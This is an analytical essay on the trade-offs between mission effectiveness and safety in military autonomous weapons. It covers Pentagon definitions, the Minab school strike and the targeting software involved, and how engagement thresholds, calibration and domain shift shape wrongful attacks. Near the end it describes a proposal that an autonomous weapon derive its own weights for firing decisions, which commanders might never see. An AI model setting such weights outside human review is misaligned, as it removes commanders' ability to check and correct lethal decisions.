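# Mission effectiveness and safety in military autonomy: the trade-offs and how organisations should manage them

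## Unintended engagements and what military autonomy changes

Military autonomy is the use of machines that carry out parts of a military task without a person directing each step. Armed forces use it for navigation, surveillance and supply, and increasingly for weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further action by an operator. It can react faster than a crew and keep working without a radio signal, but it can also attack a wrongly identified target before anyone notices the mistake. Those who build, buy or command such weapons therefore have to consider mission effectiveness and safety together. Mission effectiveness is how far the system achieves its military purpose, including protecting its own side. Safety in this field mostly means how rarely the system attacks something its users did not intend to attack.

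Most of the public documents are American. The main one is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update it, but the 2023 version was still the latest public one in early December. The directive binds only the American military, though its vocabulary is widely used elsewhere.

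### Who selects the target

The department classifies weapons by what the operator has to do. An autonomous weapon system may need nothing more from operators once they activate it. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s, arguably meets that definition, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. In early versions, which were semi-autonomous, a person flew the drone for most of the mission and its own guidance took over for the final dive.

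An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can step in and stop an engagement. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, as able to run the whole mission while a person watches. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would make the Altius, as used, semi-autonomous. As Just Security points out, a weapon's class depends on what a force allows it to do as well as on what it can do, so a change of policy can move the same drone from one class to another.

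This also makes claims about particular weapons hard to check. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest.

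The kill chain is the military term for the steps from the first sensor reading to the explosion. A radar or camera detects an object. Software or a crew member opens a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. A person or machine then identifies the object, ranks it against others, selects it for attack, chooses when to fire and guides the weapon to it. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a semi-autonomous system may do nearly all of this, including identification, ranking and timing, as long as the operator selects the target. Selection is therefore the only step that separates semi-autonomous from autonomous systems. An operator who approves a target because the software labelled it hostile has still selected it under these definitions, but may know almost nothing else about it.

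An operator's choice of target can also go out of date. The department lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves open whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks nearby under the original order.

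### The word "acceptable"

The department defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, malfunctions, enemy jamming, decoys and false signals, human error, and faulty interaction between person and machine. A system can therefore fail because an operator misreads a screen. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and it includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

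Under the policy, designs should minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense's glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This differs from the ordinary meaning of reducing the risk as far as possible, since the surest way to do that is to build a weapon that never fires.

Written as conditions, the clause is short. Let *r* stand for the risk of unintended engagements, counting both how likely they are and how bad they would be, and let *e* stand for mission effectiveness. The clause then asks for a system in which

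*r* ≤ *a* and *e* ≥ *m*,

where *a* is the highest acceptable risk and *m* is the least effectiveness that still meets the mission's objectives. If several designs or settings pass both tests, the clause does not rank them. A force may take the safest one that still does the job, or the most effective one whose risk is still acceptable, and can cite the same sentence for either. If no setting passes, something has to give, and the clause is silent on whether that should be the mission or the limit on risk. In both situations a person has to choose.

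The directive gives no value for *a*. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not state any thresholds. It also requires tests before fielding to give "sufficient confidence" without specifying how much is sufficient. The definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, so nobody can count unintended engagements until somebody has decided how much collateral damage is acceptable.

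There is a fair case for leaving the number out of a general policy. A gun that defends a warship in open sea and a munition that searches for vehicles near a town put very different people at risk, and one figure for both would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. American diplomats made a similar argument in 2016 about a nearby phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they called deliberately flexible because the right level changes with the setting. Individual weapon programmes may well have their own figures, but without a published figure, readers of the public policy can't tell whether a given weapon meets the standard.

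### Kinds of harm and kinds of success

Both *r* and *e* combine things that a force may value very differently. Friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces, hurts the side that commits it, so that side has a direct motive to prevent it. Aircraft can also show that they are friendly through a coded radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). Civilians on the ground carry no IFF transmitter, so their safety depends on what the attacker knows about a place and how seriously the attacker takes the law of war. A system that fires on whatever fails to answer an IFF signal would protect friendly aircraft with working radios and endanger everyone else in range.

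An attack can also widen a conflict. A ship that shoots down a neutral country's patrol aircraft might kill four people and bring another state into the war. A casualty count leaves out most of that harm, and the crew operating the weapon is in a poor position to assess it.

The obvious measures of effectiveness are the number of threats stopped and the losses when one gets through. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's investigation found that allied forces had intercepted most of the Iranian attacks but had not detected this drone, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, which draws on a redacted copy. A system set to fire more readily would not have helped, because the failure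 was in detection, the first step in stopping a drone. An Army major has since complained to Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against drones.

A force can also avoid losses by keeping its people away from the fighting. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS cites the scale of that rescue to argue for sending machines instead of people.

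Any argument that safety checks take too long should treat defence and bombing campaigns separately, because speed matters for different reasons in each. A crew defending against an incoming missile may die if it can't respond in time. In a bombing campaign, the attacker chooses its own pace. Faster planning lets it strike more targets before the enemy can move or hide, but slowing down rarely leads to deaths within seconds.

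The ability to operate without a radio link matters because most drones depend on one. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and then, as CSIS describes, the drone falls or drifts off course. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, and each drone could carry on to its target if the signal dropped. This ability weakens supervision, because the operator of an operator-supervised system cannot stop it once the link is gone.

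### Three cases

Suppose an air-defence battery mistakes a returning friendly jet for an enemy missile, and the operator trusts the label on the screen and fires. This is an unintended engagement, because commanders meant to attack enemy missiles and the jet was not one. In one sense the operator did mean to hit that track, so the definition gives the right answer only if we judge intention by what the object really was. The engagement is also a failure, whether the wrong label came from the software, a broken IFF set or the operator.

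Suppose a weapon hits the right building but kills more civilians than anyone expected. The commander had estimated two deaths and would still have gone ahead if the estimate had been five. If four people die, the harm is within what the commander had accepted, so the definition does not cover the strike, assuming it also complied with the law and the rules of engagement. If twelve die, the result is outside the commander's intent, and the definition seems to cover it. The strike may still have been lawful, because the law of war compares the military advantage with the civilian harm that the attacker expected beforehand. Two commanders with different tolerances could therefore order the same strike, with the same result, and only one would have an unintended engagement to report.

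The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is harder to classify. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. More than 150 people died, around 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Iranian officials cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The missiles do not seem to have gone astray. A UN fact-finding mission rejected the claim that an attack on the neighbouring military base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) on the advocacy site Antiwar.com.

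The planners were mistaken about what the building was. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled it a military target because the site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which draws on press accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

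If commanders believed they were attacking a military building, Minab was an unintended engagement, by the same reasoning as for the friendly jet. It is much less clear that it was a failure in the directive's sense, because a missile that hits coordinates chosen in advance has performed as designed. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including the database and the planning software. So a force could test such a missile as thoroughly as the directive requires and still destroy a school with it.

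CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating targeting software itself as a weapon system. But its proposed definition covers software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and according to every published account, people approved the targets in Iran. CSIS also uses looser wording that includes any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and only that wording would clearly cover a case like Minab.

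The UN mission concluded that the United States directed the strike at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that this recklessness went beyond negligence and made the attack a war crime. An engagement that counts as unintended under the directive can therefore still be reckless under the law. The mission also reported that the Americans had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which is a different explanation from an old label that nobody corrected. The public record does not show how the two explanations fit together.

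### What is known about AI's part in Minab

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources in one program, can suggest targets and helps staff plan strikes. Early reporting did not blame the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who build target lists years ahead. They said AI would have been more likely to catch the mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

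In September Bloomberg reported a less reassuring account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays its main points. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, expected the software to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the site.

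Both accounts trace the mistake to people and old data, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. The later one adds that staff thought the software was making a check that it was not, and so took the absence of a warning as reassurance. That is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A CNN report from July is harder to reconcile with the later account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Either the two reports concern different software or one of them is wrong about what the staff saw. The difference affects the remedy, because better warnings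 would help little if staff were already dismissing them.

No published evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or that it chose the school by itself. Palantir maintains that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing suggests its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some. Such a check was therefore feasible, though nobody has shown that it would have caught the error at Minab. It is also not known whether a staff working from the same database without Maven would have struck the school. That staff would probably have prepared fewer targets in the same time, or spent longer on each.

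The official findings that could answer these questions remain unpublished. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that in October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report, which had been almost finished for months, would be released after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released it by late November. Until it does, the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on anonymous officials.

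## The engagement threshold: missed threats against wrongful attacks

The planners at Minab trusted a record that was wrong, but crews and weapons more often have incomplete evidence. A fast, descending radar track that is silent on IFF could be a missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. A person or software has to decide whether to fire while the doubt remains. The engagement threshold is how strong the evidence that a track is hostile must be before the system or its crew fires. A low threshold lets fewer threats through but causes more wrongful attacks, and a high threshold does the opposite. For these calculations, a wrongful attack is any attack on a track that is not a threat.

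### Overlapping evidence

Engineers analyse this choice with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Suppose that software scores every track by how much it looks like a threat. Missiles tend to score high and airliners low. But a sensor measures only a few features, and does so imperfectly, so some missiles score lower than some airliners.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an autonomous weapon system that encounters only targets and "noise", meaning things that resemble targets but that it should not attack. The scores of each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves partly overlap. The system's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The larger it is, the less the curves overlap.

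The weapon fires on every track that scores above a cut-off. A threat above the cut-off is a hit, and a threat below it is a miss. A non-threat above the cut-off is a false alarm, which for a weapon means a wrongful attack. A non-threat below it is a correct rejection. Lowering the cut-off turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into wrongful attacks.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of threats hit against the share of non-threats attacked at every possible cut-off. Each point is a combination of effectiveness and risk that the system can deliver. The Department of Defense requires risk at an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", which in effect means there must be a point on the curve that satisfies both conditions. A system with a poor sensor may have no such point.

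### The decision rule

Where on the curve a force should sit depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a threat, given everything the crew knows. Let *Cw* be the cost of a wrongful attack and *Cm* the cost of a missed threat, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the crew fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*Cw*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pCm*. Firing is the better choice when

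(1 − *p*)*Cw* < *pCm*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cm*).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 90%, and the crew should fire only when it is more than 90% sure that a track is a threat. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful attack, the threshold is 10%, and the crew should fire at many tracks that are probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies the same logic to a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

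The engagement threshold depends only on the harm assigned to a wrongful attack relative to a missed threat, so doubling both values leaves it unchanged. A commander therefore doesn't have to assign an absolute value to a life, but does have to say how many missed threats would be as bad as one wrongful attack.

### A thousand tracks

An invented example shows how difficult this trade-off can be for the defender. A system observes 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are threats. Scores average 0 for non-threats and 2 for threats, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so *d′* is 2.

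| Cut-off | Threats engaged, of 10 | Non-threats engaged, of 990 | Chance that a track exactly at the cut-off is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 157 | 1% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 36% |

The last column gives the threshold probability that corresponds to each cut-off score. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a track is a threat are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A score of *x* multiplies those odds by e^(2*x* − 2), which is how many times more likely a threat is than a non-threat to produce that score. At a score of 3 the multiplier is about 55, so the odds become 55 to 99, a probability of 36%. Despite this strong evidence, the track is still more likely to be harmless because harmless tracks are so much more common.

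Each cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad a missed threat is compared with a wrongful attack, even if nobody holds that judgement. A cut-off of 1 is the best choice only for a force that considers a missed threat 99 times as bad. For a cut-off of 2 the ratio is about 13, and for 3 it is still nearly 2.

A force that holds the opposite view, that a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, needs a cut-off of about 4.4. It would then engage 0.08 of the ten threats, or practically none. If a missed threat counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful attack as nine, never firing results in 10 units of harm, the cut-off of 4.4 in 9.97, and the cut-off of 3 in 20.4. The sensor is therefore close to useless for this force at any cut-off.

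### Improving discrimination

If a better sensor moved the averages four standard deviations apart, a cut-off of 3 would lead the system to engage 8.4 threats and 1.3 non-threats. To engage as many threats with the old sensor, it would have to make 157 wrongful attacks. With the better sensor, the cautious force would set its cut-off at 3.7, engage 6.2 threats and make about 0.1 wrongful attacks. Its total harm would fall from 9.97 units to 4.8.

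Changing the cut-off moves a system along its ROC curve, while better discrimination improves the curve itself. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example from insurance. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.02 changed which cases the software flagged but left the ROC curve exactly the same. So when a manufacturer reports that new software has halved wrongful attacks, the figure means little without the number of missed threats, because raising the cut-off on the old software could have had the same effect.

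A second check can improve discrimination if it relies on separate evidence. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the outcomes when an operator and a machine can each block an attack. A protected person or object is harmed only if both are wrong, but a legitimate target is spared if either is wrong. In the example with *d′* of 2, if the machine and the operator each use a cut-off of 1 and judge from unrelated evidence, together they engage 7.1 threats and make 25 wrongful attacks. A single check with the same number of wrongful attacks would engage only 5.2 threats. But if the operator judges only from the machine's score, the second check adds nothing, and the result is again 8.4 threats and 157 wrongful attacks.

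Waiting also helps, because a track usually becomes clearer as it gets closer. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* relays a suggestion from Larry Lewis, who studied friendly fire at the Center for Naval Analyses, that an uncrewed system can wait or move in for a better look, since losing it kills no one. Waiting or moving closer improves the evidence, and a missed threat does less harm when only a machine is at risk.

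Better identification can make a force more effective as well as safer. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, observed in *Who Goes There* (1993) that fear of friendly fire was the main limit on using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area. A reliable way to tell friend from foe would let commanders use both together.

### The ship and the city

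With bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off has a short formula:

*x** = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(*N*/*T*) × (*Cw*/*Cm*)],

where *N* is the number of non-threats and *T* the number of threats. More harmless traffic pushes the cut-off up, and so does a higher cost for wrongful attacks. A costlier leak, meaning a threat that gets through, pushes it down.

Suppose a warship in open sea is under missile attack and has 20 tracks on its screens, ten of them missiles. A single missile that gets through could kill much of the crew, so a missed threat is treated as nine times as bad as a wrongful attack. With a *d′* of 2, the best cut-off is about −0.1. On average, the ship then engages 9.8 of the ten missiles and 5.4 of the ten harmless tracks. That may be tolerable if the harmless tracks are decoys and debris. If one of them might be an airliner, the captain needs a ratio that gives more weight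 to wrongful attacks.

A patrol near a city faces the reverse. Suppose it meets the same ten threats among 10,000 tracks instead of 1,000. With a cut-off of 3, the weapon still engages 1.6 threats, but wrongful attacks rise from 1.3 to 13.5. The weapon's error rate per harmless track hasn't changed, but there are now about ten times as many harmless tracks.

The share of tracks that are threats also changes what a given piece of evidence means. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when only that share has changed. Aboard the ship, where half the tracks are missiles, a certain score might mean a 90% chance of a missile. Where one track in a hundred is a threat, the same score would mean about an 8% chance. A crew that kept the same habits when moving between these settings would badly misjudge the threat, even if it read the radar correctly.

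Something like this happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American and allied forces deployed about 60 firing units of Patriot, an air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If each sortie is one track, the evidence had to be more than 4,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft for the odds to be even. The imbalance was probably worse, because several batteries could see the same flight, and the board estimated possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Yet the batteries ran largely automatically, which the board thought right for heavy missile attacks. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. The base rate doesn't explain those losses by itself,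 because other things also went wrong, including the IFF equipment, but it made even a tiny error rate dangerous.

### Costs that nobody has agreed

The rule is only as good as its inputs, which include estimates of the harm from a wrongful attack and from a missed threat. There is no standard figure for the first. The second changes from minute to minute, depending on whether the missile is heading for empty desert or a barracks. Douer and Meyer note that the values may come from the operator, the designer or the organisation that deploys the weapon, who may disagree. A designer who worries about losing ships and an operator who worries about shooting down airliners could both follow the rule correctly and fire at different tracks.

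An organisation can at least find out how much the disagreement matters. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the same formula to allocating donated kidneys, evaluates its policies at seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, chosen in advance. An armed force could do the same for a weapon. If the best cut-off barely changes across the ratios its commanders find reasonable, they needn't agree on one, but in the example of a thousand tracks the cut-off changes a great deal.

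The formula also assumes that both harms can be measured on one scale. People can compare a lost drone with a wasted interceptor, but it is much harder to compare dead sailors with dead passengers, or either with a war against a neutral state. And the law forbids some attacks however useful they would be, so those limits have to apply whatever the result of the calculation.

Human crews also shift their engagement thresholds. In a Canadian defence experiment, Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, studied how people tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Without being ordered to, participants seem to have lowered their criteria slightly when enemy soldiers showed uncertain cues and raised them considerably when friendly soldiers did. Replacing a crew with software removes these shifts, but it also removes the crew's ability to become more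 careful when the situation is unclear.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold applies to a probability, while a neural network produces a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two match only if the network is calibrated. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the exact condition for a classifier with *K* classes:

P(*Yk* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *sk* for every class *k*.

If the system is calibrated, 90% of the tracks it scores at 0.9 for "missile" should be missiles. According to a scikit-learn worked example about bank loans, a user can safely take the cut-off straight from the cost ratio if the model is calibrated and the data are plentiful and representative.

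Networks often fail this condition. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that sorts small photographs into vehicles and animals. On 10,000 test images, its scores were far too extreme. Applying the paper's fitted correction turns a raw score of 0.90 into a probability of about 56%, and 0.99 into 66%. A crew that used the 90% rule on such raw scores would fire at tracks with little better than an even chance of being threats. It would be treating a wrongful attack as 1.3 times as bad as a miss, while believing it was treating it as nine times as bad.

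Developers can usually correct miscalibrated confidence scores by fitting an adjustment on fresh data, though not every method works. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several methods on radar images of military vehicles. Temperature scaling, which softens all the scores by one common factor, did best, while two other well-known methods helped little or made calibration worse. When only a tenth of the training images were available, changing a single setting in one of the weaker methods cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6. This sensitivity is a practical concern because militaries often have few images of enemy equipment.

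One correction for the whole system may not be enough. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) proves that if a detector's scores are less reliable for distant objects, the cut-off that minimises expected loss changes with distance. In detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words, scores can also depend on the wording. In images of crops, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that the same object could score 0.78 under one description and 0.15 under another, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would accept it under the first and reject it under the second.

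Calibration does not improve a system's ability to tell threats from non-threats. The usual corrections for a two-way choice rescale the scores but keep the tracks in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change. A perfectly calibrated system can still be too poor at identifying threats to be useful, but it will then give low probabilities, and a crew that follows the rule will hold fire.

### New places and missing vehicles

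Calibration also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks that name vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which a sensor can take through cloud and at night. On the standard set of ten military vehicles, a modern network was 99% accurate. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the ground around the vehicle was enough to get much of the score.

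Shaya tested the effect of changing the ground with a newer collection of images, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in several places. Accuracy was 96.8% on the kinds of scene used in training and 22.8% on new ones. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background was itself causing errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. Accuracy also depended on the steepness of the radar's view. It averaged 57% when that angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one used in training, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the same weakness across the field. A military contractor with private data may get better results than these public tests, but a test at one site, from one angle, would not show whether it had.

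Shaya's last experiment is the most relevant to wrongful attacks. Recognition systems match what they detect against a library of known vehicles, and real libraries have gaps. Shaya trained networks with images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle but left out images of ten other types at that angle. With an angular gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those ten types was 9%, compared with 22% when all 40 types were missing at the test angle. The networks labelled almost 90% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30. A bus missing from the library would thus be labelled a missile launcher if that were the nearest match. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the published results count only the labels and leave out the scores behind them, so a high cut-off might have stopped some of the errors.

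Recalibrating before deployment doesn't solve this, because the usual methods assume that the new conditions resemble the old. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that methods based on the original data overestimate how accurate a network will be in new surroundings. A review of two driving studies in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recalibration in fog could correct a detector's confidence while its ability to locate objects still got worse. Both studies also tuned their cut-offs only once, on familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new weather.

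A force can test whether a cut-off still holds in a new place. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes such a test for the laser sensors of cars. It uses data from the new condition to calculate a range for the true error rate. The cut-off is applicable if the whole range lies within the target, not applicable if the whole range lies outside it, and "not determined" if the range straddles it. The "not determined" result is valuable for a weapon because a force short of data may be tempted to treat an inconclusive test as a pass. Franck and colleagues offer a chart for spotting a loss of calibration during use, but it requires data on what each object really was, which may take weeks to establish after an attack.

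The system can also refer doubtful tracks to a person. Shaya suggests doing this whenever the viewing angle is too far from any in the library, which the system can work out from the radar's position without a better network. The rule must then include a penalty for delay. If the penalty is 9 for a wrongful attack, 1 for a missed threat and 0.5 for a referral, and the person always decides correctly, the system should fire when the probability of a threat is above 94%, hold fire when it is below 50% and refer everything in between. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) found that a robot should act on all its predictions when the penalty for an error was low, but on only the more certain ones when it was 20 times the penalty for a referral. Both calculations leave out what happens if the fallback fails. In air defence it often could, because the person may have only seconds to decide,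 using the same screen.

### An enemy who adapts

Unlike weather, an enemy tries to fool the sensor. A pilot who learns that a system ignores slow, high tracks will fly slow and high. Threats then score closer to airliners, and *d′* shrinks even though the equipment hasn't changed. An enemy can also send cheap decoys, which are harmless but score high, to make the defender use up its interceptors.

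There is little measured evidence on this. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on ordinary photographs of military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. Its score, averaged over many cut-offs, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. The vehicles were close and plainly visible, so the detector mostly found them but confused one type with another. When the researchers used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures, the score rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half the loss. Results improved greatly for foliage and netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, they were if anything slightly worse until the researchers tuned the generator on real examples.

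So a defender can partly catch up if it knows what camouflage the enemy is using. But the experiment covers only one round with existing kinds of camouflage, and nobody was designing new camouflage to defeat the retrained detector. A cut-off that was right last month may be wrong now for reasons that no pre-war test could have covered.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

All of this assumes that someone chooses the threshold. Douer and Meyer note that in real systems the value is in the program, and it can end up there without anyone having considered wrongful attacks.

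The simplest way to set a threshold is to use the software's default. The scikit-learn library labels a case positive when its estimated probability is above 0.5, a rule its manual describes as "hard-coded" and "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports that common evaluations of object detectors fix the cut-off at values such as 0.3 or 0.5. For YOLO, a popular family of detectors, the conventional default is 0.25, according to *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026), a study of microscope images. Developers who want a better cut-off usually pick the one with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. F1 does not account for how much harm each kind of error causes. In the microscope study, F1 barely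 changed between cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.7 and so gave little guidance. After a separate check, the researchers chose 0.025, a tenth of the default.

The choice can be even harder to notice when it comes from the training data. Threats are rare, so a developer may train a network on equal numbers of threats and non-threats to make learning easier, then leave the cut-off at 0.5. After such training, a score of 0.5 means the evidence fits a threat and a non-threat equally well. In the example of a thousand tracks, this is the cut-off of 1, which gives 157 wrongful attacks. The developer has in effect decided that a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a wrongful attack, and may never have discussed how bad either error is.

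The loss function, the formula for error that a network learns to minimise, can have the same effect. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the share of each class and the weight on each type of error enter the expected loss only as a single ratio, so making threats 99 times as common in training is equivalent to weighting a missed threat 99 times as heavily. An engineer who raises that weight because the network keeps missing threats also changes the engagement threshold, unless someone corrects for it afterwards.

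None of these studies examined a fielded weapon, so they show only that a default could end up in one. Some researchers would deliberately leave the choice to the system. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous weapon system could simulate many scenarios, derive its own weights for protecting its side and for keeping civilian harm proportionate, and then decide whether to fire. A commander would still set the rules of engagement but might never see the weights.

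Elkan advised leaving the training data as they are, having the software estimate probabilities, and explicitly weighing the harm of each kind of error at the end. The probabilities may still be poorly calibrated or unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, but a developer who works this way has to ask someone for the ratio of those harms before finishing the program.

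## When safety costs effectiveness, when it does not, and which limits are fixed

The ratio of harms determines the engagement threshold only for a given sensor, crew and set of procedures, and a force can change all three. Whether more safety reduces effectiveness depends largely on which problems the force has already fixed.

### The efficiency frontier

Suppose a force lists every way it could carry out a mission with the people, equipment and time it has. It scores each option for *r*, the risk of unintended engagements, and *e*, mission effectiveness. Option B dominates option A if

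*rB* ≤ *rA* and *eB* ≥ *eA*,

and B is strictly better on at least one of the two. Once the force has crossed out every dominated option, the ones left form the efficiency frontier. A force on the frontier can become safer only by giving up some effectiveness. A force inside it can gain on both counts.

The ROC curve is the frontier for one sensor read in one way. In the example of a thousand tracks, adding a second check based on separate evidence stopped more threats than a single check did, for the same number of wrongful attacks. If a second observer is idle, a force that relies on the single check is inside its frontier, because it could stop more threats without making more wrongful attacks. The force may not be inside its frontier if that observer would have to leave another radar unattended, because performance there would suffer.

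Nobody can directly observe the frontier between safety and effectiveness. A force learns that it was inside the frontier when it finds a change that improves both, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. So an officer who says that a new safety rule will lead to more deaths is making a factual claim about where the force stands relative to the frontier, and the claim may be true for some units but not others.

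### What happened in Afghanistan

The best-known evidence that safety and effectiveness can improve together comes from Larry Lewis, the analyst who suggested that uncrewed systems could wait for a better look. Lewis represented CNA, a nonprofit research organisation, at Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a lessons-learned division of the US Joint Staff. The division's report, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), examined ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. From mid-2009 ISAF changed how it operated and caused fewer civilian casualties, with "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no apparent increase in its own losses.

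Planners looked for ways to avoid using heavy weapons, such as positioning snipers beforehand. Surveillance crews worked out the "pattern of life", or what people in a place normally do, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake farm work for an ambush. Training stressed waiting when it was safe to wait. CNA (2018) attributes much of the progress to making decisions earlier, which left soldiers with fewer to make under pressure.

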